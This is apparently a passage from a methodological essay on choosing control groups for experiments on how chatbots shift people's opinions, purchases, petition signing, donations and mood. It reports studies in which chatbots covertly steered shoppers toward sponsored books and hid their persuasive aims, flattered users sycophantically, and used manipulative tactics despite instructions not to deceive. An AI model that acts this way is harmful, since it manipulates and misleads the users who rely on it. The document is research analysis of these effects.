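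### When the default chatbot moderates people

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann, does have a group without AI, and the paper's results point the other way. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions, such as how much money to invest or share. They first said which way they were leaning. They then had no chat, a chat with a baseline chatbot meant to resemble ordinary ChatGPT, or a chat with a more sycophantic version, and made their final choice.

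The baseline chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to bring up a consideration if it supported the person's leaning. Yet compared with no chat, it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. In a separate survey of 249 researchers, 82.3% had expected it to move those choices further apart.

The more sycophantic chatbot left people's choices further apart than the baseline chatbot did (p < 0.001), but made no significant difference compared with no chat (p = 0.34). The extra sycophancy mostly cancelled the moderating effect that an ordinary chat would have had. A researcher with only the baseline control would therefore conclude that sycophantic instructions polarise people, while one with only the no-chat control would conclude that a sycophantic chatbot is harmless.

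Conlon and Schwardmann think the baseline chatbot moderated people because it was informative as well as agreeable. It still mentioned things they had overlooked, and on tasks with a correct answer it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. In the number puzzle, people received no information except the chatbot's examples, so if it chose agreeable ones, people had nothing else to correct them. This would explain how default chatbots can mislead people in one experiment and help them in another, so researchers can't assume which way an ordinary chat will move people on a new topic.

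### Choosing the generic chatbot

A defender of the unprompted control can reply that the experiment should subtract the effects of the model's default behavior. If a company adds a hidden instruction to a chatbot that people already use, any agreeableness in the default model was there before and would remain if the company removed the instruction.

This reply is right if the conclusion is about the instruction. T − G can't show whether asking a chatbot about Ukraine is a good idea, because someone who doesn't ask also avoids the default chatbot's influence. Researchers also need G − O or G − N to answer that question.

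T − G also depends on how the default model behaves, which can change with each release. If a new version argues more forcefully without being asked, the measured effect of an instruction to persuade will shrink, even if the persuasive chatbot changes opinions as much as before. Some evidence suggests that defaults don't differ greatly. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences between their six models in how they changed opinions. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found that their baseline chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average, with no clear trend over time.

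Researchers can instead instruct the control chatbot to be impartial. To isolate the effect of agreeing with people, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used a neutral chatbot instructed to present several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. A control that challenges people would be less suitable because being challenged has its own effects. For example, a sycophantic chatbot can make people less willing to repair a conflict than a critical one does, but the criticism may cause part of that difference.

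The experiments with a generic chat on the same topic therefore used quite different controls.

| Source | What the generic chatbot had instructions to do |
|---|---|
| Walter | Validate people's opinions and avoid changing them |
| Rathje and colleagues | Nothing |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Keep its model name and maker secret |
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Resemble a consumer chatbot |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Stay impartial and present several perspectives |

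A chatbot instructed to be impartial gives researchers a comparison they can describe and reproduce, but few people use one in daily life. A chatbot without added instructions is closer to what people use, though researchers have to measure how it behaves. A study with enough participants could include both, and the difference between their effects would show how much the model's default behaviour influences people's views.

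### Checking the transcripts

A generic chatbot may persuade people whatever its instructions say. Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative tactics in 8.8% of replies from a chatbot instructed not to deceive anyone. If the control chatbot argues for the same position as the persuasion chatbot, T − G will be too small.

Researchers can fairly easily keep an off-topic control chat away from the policies being studied. Hewitt and colleagues told their travel chatbot to discuss only travel, because participants who had just answered policy questions might have raised those policies out of curiosity. A generic chat on the same topic has to discuss the policies, so researchers need to read what the chatbot wrote to check for persuasion.

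Researchers can't rely on participants to notice a chatbot's slant. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased, even though both had instructions to take a side. Participants in a control group may therefore rate their chatbot as neutral only because it agreed with them.

Walter used GPT-4o to check all 566 conversations from his second experiment against the list of ten arguments and to note any other arguments. AI conversations contained a median of five arguments, compared with three in human conversations. The same procedure would have been more useful in his first experiment, where it could have shown whether the neutral chatbot argued for the middle position or for the participant's own.

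Conlon and Schwardmann checked this more thoroughly. They listed 201 considerations, each favouring one side of a decision, and had Claude Sonnet 4 mark which ones the chatbot raised in about 10,000 conversations. Claude also rated how agreeable and flattering the chatbot was. Human assistants rated a random subset, and their ratings correlated strongly with Claude's. On average, 62% of the considerations the baseline chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning.

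A chatbot's replies depend partly on what the participant writes, so a transcript may be slanted because the participant kept asking for arguments on one side. To check for this, Conlon and Schwardmann also analysed the chatbot's first replies to 60 standard messages, two for each decision, with the user leaning a different way in each. The slant was 23 percentage points in these replies and 29 in the full conversations, so most of it didn't come from what participants wrote.

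Deleting generic-arm conversations that contain persuasion would undo the random assignment, just as discarding short chats would. It is better to report how often the persuasion occurred and estimate how much it could matter. Suppose one-sided arguments for the target position appear in 90% of conversations in the targeted arm and 20% in the generic arm, and that T − G is 6 points. If the instruction affects people only by making such arguments appear, the effect of hearing them is about 6 / (0.9 − 0.2), or 8.6 points. But the instruction probably also makes the arguments longer and more frequent in conversations that would have contained some anyway. In that case, 8.6 is too high, and the 6-point difference is the safer figure to report.

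## Effects on goals, choices and actions

Experimenters count a conversation as having changed someone's goal if it leads her to state a different intention, make a different choice or act differently. For example, she might resolve to apologise to her sister, pick one novel over another, or sign a petition. These measures can give different results, since people don't do everything they intend. They also don't show how deep a change goes. A chatbot might change which thriller a shopper buys without changing her desire for a thriller.

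Researchers have more difficulty estimating what a person would have chosen without the conversation than what opinion she would have held. Her answer to an opinion question before the chat is a good estimate of what she would have said later without it. But someone who asks a chatbot to suggest a novel often has none in mind, and asking her to name one beforehand might commit her to a choice she would otherwise have left open. Conlon and Schwardmann asked people before the chat which way they were leaning, which works for a decision such as how much to invest but not for a choice among thousands of products.

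She also came to the chatbot for help, so a chatbot that left her as undecided as before would have been useless. Its effect should be compared with that of the help she would otherwise have had. A search engine, a friend and a chatbot with no hidden aim might each have led her to a different book.

Without a first answer to adjust for, estimates are also less precise. A yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of up to 50 percentage points. At that maximum, detecting a 10-point difference takes 15.7 × 50² / 10², or about 390 people per arm, by the sample-size formula given earlier.

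### Steering undecided shoppers

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, made up for the lack of a first answer by randomising the products as well as the people. In early 2026, 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers secretly labelled a random fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored. Whatever a person's taste, the book they would have picked anyway had a one in five chance of being sponsored, so without promotion about 20% of choices would have been sponsored books.

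Participants used one of five versions of the shop, with about 400 people in each. The chat versions ran on five different language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Condition | How participants shopped | How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search–Placement (SP) | Search engine, ten results per page | Two at the top of each page | 22.4% |
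| Chat–Placement (CP) | Chatbot, five books per search | First in the row of suggestions, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chat–Persuasion (CPer) | Same chatbot interface | Chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| Chat–Persuasion, Explicit (CPer–Exp) | Same chatbot interface | As in CPer, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Chat–Persuasion, Subtle (CPer–Sbt) | Same chatbot interface | As in CPer, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% |

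The persuasive chatbot (CPer) led to sponsored choices 38.8 points more often than the search engine did. This total splits in two:

61.2 − 22.4 = (61.2 − 26.8) + (26.8 − 22.4) = 34.4 + 4.4.

The instruction to persuade accounts for 34.4 points, or 89% of the total, and the switch from search to chat accounts for the other 4.4. The effect of the switch is not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported standard errors, runs from about −2 to 10 points, so the chat format might add nothing or a fair amount. The 4.4 points also include any effect of layout, because the first of five suggestions may attract more attention than the first two of ten search results.

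The 34.4-point difference is between targeted persuasion and a generic chat about the same products. Most generic controls can be skewed by a chatbot's tendency to recommend certain products, such as bestsellers. Here, sponsorship was random, so the books the chatbot tended to recommend were no more likely than others to be sponsored, and this tendency couldn't raise or lower the control rate on average.

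Demand effects are also an unlikely explanation. Only 22.3% of people in the CPer condition said afterwards that they had noticed any bias. Even if all of them had picked a sponsored book just to please the researchers, they would have added at most 22.3 points, which is less than the 34.4-point effect.

The chatbots steered people partly by criticizing the alternatives. Their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and they often attached caveats to the others. Conversations with more of these one-sided caveats were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, although the caveats were not randomly assigned.

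The "Sponsored" label lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant, though the data are compatible with a reduction of about 12 points. Instructions to hide the persuasion lowered the rate by 20.5 points, but it remained 13.8 points above the neutral chatbot's rate. These comparisons are slightly weaker than those among SP, CP and CPer, because the researchers ran those three conditions in January and the other two in February. Random assignment therefore doesn't guarantee that the January and February participants were alike.

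### What the choice was worth

Salvi and colleagues tested whether participants wanted the books they had chosen by offering each of them $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences among the five conditions. The researchers take this as a sign of real conviction, reasoning that people who had merely given in to a chatbot would readily take the money.

But in every condition, more than 60% of people preferred a dollar to a book that sold for $3 to $10. Most participants evidently cared little about the book they ended up with. People are probably easier to steer on choices that matter little to them, so the result may not carry over to choosing a laptop or a pension.

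The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share keeping their book fell by 1.2 percentage points after search, by 3.2 after the neutral chat and by about 5 in each of the persuasion conditions. Five points is roughly one in seven of the people who had kept their book. Since the share also fell after the neutral chat, persuasion itself may account for only about 2 of the 5 points.

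Logistical problems prevented the researchers from giving participants the eBooks, so they paid each person the price of the book instead. They learned of the problems only after collecting the data, so this can't have affected anyone's choice.

### Signing petitions and giving money

Petitions are a simpler case than a catalogue of books, because researchers can define the act in advance and count who does it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two petition experiments in the United Kingdom, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs.

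People in the treatment group talked for about seven minutes with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them to sign a petition without revealing that aim. The control group talked to an AI about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. Everyone then had the chance to sign. A signature counted only if the person opened the petition's page, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind it and submitted the form.

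| Outcome | First experiment (8,000 people) | Second experiment (9,950 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directed charity money to the petition's organisation rather than elsewhere | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of own bonus donated to the organisation | +4.9 points | not measured |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised 3p each, out of 100 | +2.3 clicks | not measured |

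All of these effects were statistically significant, but the effect on clicks was not significant without the petition about child poverty. The effect on signatures was larger in the second experiment, which used different instructions, newer models and some different petitions, so the increase can't be clearly attributed to any one of these changes.

A participant who wants to please the researchers may raise her rating of a policy, which makes the rating inaccurate. This is less of a problem when a study measures actions, because an organisation still gets her signature if she signs its petition for the same reason. But people who sign because they are in a paid study might not sign when a chatbot asks them at home.

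Because the control chats were off-topic, some of the effect may come from discussing the cause for seven minutes. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, such as stirring up emotion, helping people plan when and how they would act, and asking for a series of growing commitments. Their effects on signing ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points. The weakest strategy was more than two thirds as effective as the strongest, which suggests that most of the effect came from something the strategies shared. All eight chatbots discussed the cause as well as asking for a signature. A chatbot that answered questions about pig farming without asking for anything might also have produced some of those signatures.

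One control topic, recycling, may have made the estimates slightly too low. Chatting about it could make people more willing to sign the petitions on trees and climate change, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

### The gap between opinions and actions

Hackenburg and colleagues also asked people how much they supported the petition before and after the chat. In the second experiment, support rose by 0.15 standard deviations. A yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of at most 50 percentage points, so the 19.7-point rise in signing equals at least 0.39 standard deviations. On this scale, the chatbots' effect on signing was more than twice their effect on support.

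The chatbots that changed opinions most weren't the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on opinions and signatures was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither correlation is significantly different from zero, but with so few data points, the 95% confidence intervals are wide: about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second. These correlations alone therefore can't rule out a fairly strong relationship.

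The results for information are more convincing. In the first experiment, chatbots told to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for chatbots given other persuasive instructions, but they did no better at gaining signatures (12 points against 13). In the second experiment, giving facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for gaining signatures. Across conditions, how much people said they had learned correlated strongly with changes in opinion (0.87 and 0.85) but not with signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

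Part of the explanation seems to be that the two effects occur in different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who did. For example, one chatbot might move twenty opponents of a petition to a neutral view without getting any of them to sign, while another might get twenty supporters to sign without changing their opinions. A study that measured only opinions would detect the first chatbot's effect and miss the second's, and a study that measured only signatures would do the reverse.

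A study that measures only opinions can show that a chatbot changes them, but it is a poor guide to which chatbot would gain a campaign the most signatures. It would also miss a chatbot that gets supporters to act without changing their opinions. The earlier British findings that facts outperform deep canvassing, that conversation outperforms a static message and that tailoring adds less than half a point all come from opinion ratings. The finding about facts has already turned out differently for actions, and the other two might too.

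Actions aren't always easier to change than opinions. Akbulut and colleagues' chatbots influenced beliefs more consistently than behaviour, although their control group read slanted cards instead of having an off-topic chat. The petitions were also an easy request, because signing one takes a minute and costs nothing, and people who already agree with it have little reason to refuse.

### Donations to Save the Children

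In the fourth experiment of Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with expert persuaders, 2,888 people had a text conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Of these, 1,528 talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,019 to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The remaining 341, the control group, chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political subject.

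Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more on average (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0), and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more (1.5 to 11.6). The 14.7p difference between the AI and canvasser groups arose partly because the AI persuaded 6 percentage points more people to donate, and partly because donors in the AI group gave about 13p more each.

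The AI's 14.7p lead over the canvassers is better established than the claim that it was more than three times as effective, because the ratio depends on the control group, which was small. If the canvassers' true effect was 11.6p, the top of its interval, the same lead would put the AI's effect at 26.3p, or 2.3 times as much. If the canvassers' true effect was 1.5p, the AI's would be 16.2p, or nearly eleven times as much.

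The comparison with canvassers also partly makes up for the lack of a generic chat about the charity. Both the canvassers and the AI discussed Save the Children and tried to raise money for it, so discussing the charity can't explain the 14.7p, though it could explain some of the 21.3p. However, the canvassers were working in an unfamiliar medium, since they had to type their appeals to strangers and couldn't paste in prepared text.

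The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, such as how a small sum helps a particular child. This is also information, but it is about the donation the person is considering rather than child poverty in general. In the petition experiments, explaining what individual actions achieve was one of the eight strategies that increased signing.

The effect on donations also seems to depend on what the chatbot asks for. In the first petition experiment, the chatbots asked for a signature, and donations rose by only 4.9% of the bonus. In a different experiment, the AI asked for a donation, and giving rose by 21.3%. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models, charities and bonuses. Still, a chatbot's influence on one act may be a poor guide to its influence on another, even when both support the same kind of cause.

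### Making up after a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict, such as one over excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business, and discuss it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The repair score averaged three items: whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves.

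In one arm of the experiment, a sycophantic chatbot endorsed what the participant had done, and in the other, the chatbot disapproved. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to the disapproving one, a difference of about 10%. They also rated themselves 1.03 points higher on being in the right.

These are stated intentions, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised. In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a written conflict, read a single AI reply, and wrote a message to the other person. Among the messages Cheng and colleagues analysed, 75% of those written after a disapproving reply contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% of those written after a sycophantic one. Writing a message is closer to acting than giving a rating is, but the recipients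 were fictional. The effects on willingness to repair were at least twice as large in these imagined conflicts (1.34 and 1.04 points) as in real ones. People may hold firmer views about their own quarrels, or the imagined ones may have been more clear-cut, since the researchers chose cases where online readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

The experiment can't establish that sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions, as the paper's title says, because it had no off-topic or no-AI arm. Judging from the reported figures, willingness to repair averaged about 4.9 after disapproval and 4.4 after flattery, but we can't tell whether flattery lowered willingness or disapproval raised it. Rathje and colleagues addressed this ambiguity with their chat about pets. It's also possible that both chatbots lowered willingness, the disapproving one by less. If being told off by a machine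 makes people defensive, those who only recalled their quarrel might have averaged, say, 5.2.

The disapproving chatbot was also an extreme comparison. Its instructions, given in an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), were to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" whatever the person had done. It would therefore have criticized even someone who had behaved well.

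Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. That is a good reason not to rely on a neutral chatbot as the control, but the study could still have included two other control groups. One group could have chatted about an unrelated topic such as holidays, which would have given them no verdict to misread. The other could have described their conflict and then completed the ratings without any chat.

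The comparison is still useful for a company deciding how its chatbot should respond to such problems. Cheng and colleagues found that commercial models endorsed users' actions about as often as their sycophantic chatbot did, so the experiment gives some idea of what would happen if an ordinary chatbot became far more critical. It is less useful for judging whether people should ask a chatbot for advice at all, because that depends on what they would otherwise do. Someone who would otherwise have asked a blunt friend, for example, may be less likely to apologise after talking to a flattering chatbot. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a critic in *Science*, the researchers similarly accept that no single human baseline is ideal for their separate comparison of AI advice with human judgments, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an outside opinion.

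## Effects on mood

Someone who tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister may care more about feeling better than about whether to apologise. But her mood changes by itself much faster than her opinions do. She may be calm at breakfast, tense by noon and fine again after dinner.

People also tend to look for support when they feel worst, and their mood usually improves from there, which is regression to the mean within one person's day. In an invented example, a user's mood averages 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and she opens the chat at 35. If her ratings 20 minutes apart correlate at 0.8, her expected rating after 20 minutes is 60 − 0.8 × 25 = 40, a rise of 5 points without any conversation. If ratings six hours apart correlate at 0.3, her expected rating that evening is 52.5, a rise of 17.5. In a study without a control group, this recovery would look like an effect of the chatbot,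 and the apparent effect would be larger the later mood was measured.

Randomly assigning people to a chatbot or a control group when they want support separates the chatbot's effect from the recovery that would have happened anyway, since that recovery should be similar in both groups. Most experiments invite people when it suits the researchers. Those participants aren't in an unusually low mood, so a chatbot may have less room to improve it.

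The choice of control chat also matters more. A chat about cats probably does little to opinions on wages, which is why it can serve as a placebo there, but it may well cheer people up. For mood, the targeted chatbot has instructions to make people feel better, and the generic one discusses the same trouble without those instructions. Suppose mood rises by 8 points in the targeted arm, 3 in the generic arm, 7 in the off-topic arm and 1 in the no-AI arm. The total effect splits into

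8 − 1 = (8 − 3) + (3 − 7) + (7 − 1) = 5 − 4 + 6.

Discussing the trouble instead of cats lowers mood by 4 points here, but the instruction to comfort more than offsets this. The supportive chatbot raises mood by 7 points, only 1 point more than small talk does. Researchers who used only the off-topic control would see that 1-point difference and might conclude that the chatbot does almost nothing.

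### Personal advice and hobbies

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) used small talk as its control. The 2,302 British participants filled in questionnaires on mood and well-being, answered questions about their health, career or relationships, and then talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. In eight of the nine groups, the chatbot gave advice on the subject the person had chosen. In the ninth, it discussed hobbies and interests, and its only instruction was to stay on that subject.

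Right after the chat, well-being was 0.09 lower in the advice groups than in the hobby group (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). Two to three weeks later, the difference was 0.02, which is consistent with zero. The score combines ten questionnaires, and its units are probably close to standard deviations, so even the first difference is small. In their standard form, several of the questionnaires ask how people have felt over the past two weeks. A twenty-minute conversation can hardly change that, so the combined score may understate changes in how people felt at the time.

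People felt worse after personal advice than after talking about hobbies. The paper's abstract says that advice "temporarily reduced well-being", but the comparison with the hobby group can't establish that. The advice groups may have felt worse than if they had talked to nobody, or better but by less than the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the hobby chat gave people a temporary boost. Without a no-AI arm, that is also uncertain, because people may have cheered up just from finishing a long set of questions about their problems.

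The hobby control isolates the effect of discussing a personal problem and getting advice on it, instead of chatting about something pleasant. The hobby group also got some advice, and 59.5% later reported following it, compared with 75.6% of the advice groups.

People who followed their chatbot's advice improved more than people who didn't, whether the advice was about serious matters or hobbies. The improvement may therefore not be due to good advice about serious matters. Perhaps acting on any advice is good for people, or perhaps those who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better.

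The control also helps show whether the advice caused harm. On short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety, about 6% to 8% of participants in each condition crossed a clinical threshold or became reliably worse by the follow-up. The rates were similar after advice and after a chat about hobbies, so the advice probably wasn't responsible. This comparison would not detect a harm common to both kinds of chat.

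### A month with ChatGPT

The 28-day ChatGPT trial, which researchers at MIT ran with OpenAI, has the same limitation over a longer period. Two papers analyse the same 981 people from the trial. Participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked, and to use text or one of two voices.

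*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use. It found no significant effects of the assigned topics or voices. Participants who used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes in every condition, but they chose how much to use it, and lonely people may use a chatbot more often.

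Because every arm used ChatGPT, the trial can test whether personal conversations affect loneliness differently from non-personal ones, but not whether a month of daily conversations affects it at all. If daily conversations had made everyone 5 points lonelier, comparing the three arms would not have shown it. The average change over the month can't isolate this effect either, because it also includes natural drift. These outcomes also don't measure mood in the narrow sense, since a chat could cheer someone up for an hour every evening and still leave her just as lonely at the end of the month.

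The other paper, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, looks at whether people would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues.

| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The non-personal arm is a helpful control for this outcome because its members also used ChatGPT every day. Their preference barely changed, so familiarity with the chatbot doesn't explain the rise in the other arms. But the arms differed by 11 points at the start. If the arms were about equal in size, chance would produce a gap that wide in only about two trials in a thousand.

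Dropout may explain the gap between the arms. The researchers analysed only 981 (39%) of the 2,539 people who enrolled, after excluding those who missed daily tasks or surveys, among others. People who disliked discussing their feelings with ChatGPT had more reason to skip days in the personal arm than in the non-personal one. The analysis adjusts for people's initial preference, and regression to the mean would have narrowed the gap. Still, the people who stayed in each arm may have differed in other ways, which could also affect the comparisons of loneliness because they use the same 981 people.

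*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) describes a French experiment in which some adults were asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The conversations made people lonelier and less satisfied with life, increased depressive feelings and led them to eat more dinners alone. Yet Fortune (2026) reported that participants rated the conversations as enjoyable. Fréget suggested to Fortune that some chats may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to go out or call somebody.

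This result could be compatible with the ChatGPT trial, in which all three arms might have become lonelier to a similar degree. However, the control in the French experiment isolates the whole effect of being asked to talk to an AI about personal matters every day, including the time it takes, the AI's replies and the daily reminder of one's problems. Writing about those problems in a diary might have had a similar effect.

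UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a study in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues had 296 first-semester students text another student, chat with a supportive chatbot or write a one-sentence journal entry each day for two weeks. Only those who texted a student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The journal controls for the daily habit of taking part and, to some extent, for reflection, though writing one sentence takes much less time than a conversation. The UBC News version of the article (2026) adds that a reduction in negative mood did not lead to less loneliness, so a study that measured only mood could have reached a more favourable conclusion about the chatbot.

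### Companions, videos and solitude

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that AI companions, which are chatbot apps designed to act as a friend or partner, reduced loneliness over shorter periods. In one experiment, people recruited on Mechanical Turk rated their loneliness before and after 15 minutes of an assigned activity. Loneliness fell about as much after talking to the AI companion as after talking to a person, and more than after watching YouTube.

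| Comparison activity | What the difference from the AI companion measures |
|---|---|
| Sitting alone, with no device, person or pet | Everything the chat adds to 15 minutes of solitude |
| Using YouTube | What a conversation adds to online entertainment |
| Talking to a person | The difference between the two partners, including what people believe about them |
| Talking to a chatbot presented as a person | Only the belief that the partner is human |

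Sitting alone isn't a neutral baseline for loneliness. Fifteen minutes without a phone or a pet may make people lonelier than they would ordinarily be, which would make the chatbot look more helpful. Watching YouTube is probably a fairer comparison, since it is closer to what people do when they have nobody to talk to.

The comparison with a chatbot presented as a person is well designed because the technology stays the same. But De Freitas and colleagues planned to analyse only the people who believed the deception. Those people may be more trusting than average, or may have had unusually good conversations, so the two groups are no longer fully comparable. They also dropped 305 of the 601 participants for failing comprehension checks, mostly because of one confusing question. The results remained significant when they included the people who had failed that question.

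A further experiment compared an empathetic companion with an AI assistant that showed no empathy and a chatbot that could perform only simple tasks. Of the researchers' studies, this one comes closest to comparing targeted chat with generic chat. The researchers concluded that people became less lonely mainly because they felt heard. But the experiment didn't assign anyone to feel heard, so people whose mood had already improved may have judged the chatbot to be a better listener.

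In a week-long experiment, about 1,100 people rated their loneliness every day on a scale from 1 to 100, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. The user-experience website UX Tigers reports that loneliness fell by 10 points in the control group, so the chatbot accounted for only about 7 points of the drop among its users. Without a control group, the chatbot would have looked more than twice as effective as it was. The researchers think the daily questions made control participants feel that somebody cared about them. People may also have rated themselves as lonelier on the first day, before they were used to the question.

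### Waiting lists

Trials of therapy often use a waiting list as the control. Everyone who joins wants the treatment, and researchers randomly choose who gets it now and who gets it after the study. Both groups have sought help at a bad time, so natural recovery should be the same in both.

Heinz and colleagues (2025) used this design to test Therabot, a generative AI therapy chatbot. They studied 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and gave about half of them access for four weeks. Among people with depression, symptom scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list. The treatment effect was therefore 3.5 points, and about 43% of the improvement in the Therabot group would probably have happened without the chatbot.

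A waiting list isolates the effect of having access to the chatbot now instead of later, including the advice, the attention, the routine of logging in and the hope that treatment will help. It can't show which of these mattered, or whether the AI did more than a self-help workbook would have. Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025) describes a six-week trial that similarly compared 486 American students with and without access to an AI well-being app called Flourish. That trial has the same limitation.

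People on a waiting list may also do worse than people who never signed up. Some will be disappointed, and others may put off seeking help elsewhere because they expect treatment soon. Either would make the chatbot's effect look larger than it is.

Expectations can influence the treated group too. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports two experiments in which 944 people shared an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a stranger. Those who got the AI enjoyed the conversation more if they had asked for an AI, although another AI model rated the replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had got the partner they chose. A trial that recruits people who want a therapy chatbot may therefore find a bigger benefit than it would if people hoping for a human got the same replies.

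### A workable design

A four-week trial could deal with most of these problems. Researchers would recruit people for a study of daily mood and tell them that some might talk to an AI, so that nobody joins hoping for treatment. During the first week, everyone would rate their mood on their phone once a day at a random time. The researchers would then divide them among the four arms for two weeks, and the daily ratings would continue until a week after that. The ratings might make people feel better, but they would do so in every arm.

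People in the chat arms would also rate their mood just before and just after each conversation, to capture immediate effects. For comparison, people in the no-AI arm could press a button whenever they wanted to talk to someone, rate their mood, carry on with their day and rate it again 20 minutes later. People in the chat arms would press the same button to start a conversation, so that everyone starts in a similarly low mood. Anyone in crisis, in any arm, would need human help immediately.

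Averaging repeated ratings reduces the number of participants a trial needs. Suppose people's usual moods differ with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each person's daily mood varies around their usual level with the same standard deviation. A single rating then has a variance of 15² + 15² = 450, and two ratings a week apart correlate at 225/450 = 0.5. The average of seven daily ratings has a variance of 15² + 15²/7 = 257, and two such averages correlate at 225/257 = 0.875. The sample-size formula given earlier shows that detecting a 3-point effect takes about 590 people per arm with one rating before and one after, but about 105 with seven of each. The actual reduction would be smaller, because bad days tend to cluster together.

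The researchers should also name their primary comparison before they collect data. Four arms allow six pairwise comparisons, and three outcomes, such as mood, loneliness and anxiety, bring the total to 18. If the chatbots had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. The French researchers' pre-analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, dated 3 January 2026, set out their comparison between daily personal conversations and carrying on as usual.

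As with opinions, the right comparison depends on the decision. A health service whose patients would otherwise have nothing would need to compare targeted chat with no AI, while a company deciding whether to instruct its existing chatbot to comfort people would need to compare it with generic chat. Off-topic chat would be a poor comparison for either, though it would show whether people need to discuss their troubles to feel better.

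*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people in four arms. In three arms, people discussed personal advice topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. The fourth arm used no AI. The trial shows that a study of this size is feasible, but it had no arm in which people talked to a chatbot about other topics.

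## Whether the change lasts

To find out whether an effect lasts, researchers recontact participants days, weeks or months later and ask them the same question again. A better mood may be worth having even if it lasts only a few hours, but a campaign gains little if a voter changes their mind in September and changes it back before polling day.

### The share retained

The effect at recontact is still the difference between the treatment and control arms. Checking only whether treated participants still hold the views they had right after the chat therefore gives the wrong answer whenever the control arm's views have changed.

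Suppose support for a higher minimum wage starts at 50 in both arms. After the chats it averages 60 in the treated arm and 51 in the control arm, an effect of 9 points. Over the next month, newspapers run several stories about low pay. At recontact the treated arm still averages 60, but the control arm has risen to 56, so the effect has fallen to 4 points. The share retained is the effect at recontact divided by the effect straight after the conversation, here 4/9, or 44%. The treated arm hasn't moved back, but more than half of the chatbot's initial effect would have happened within the month anyway.

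A stable effect can also be mistaken for a lasting change in the treated arm. If the averages had fallen to 55 and 46, the treated arm would have lost half its gain, but the effect would still be 9 points and the share retained 100%. Teng and colleagues' two-week follow-up resembled the first case, since the control group's high ratings fell toward those of the persuaded group.

### An interval for the share

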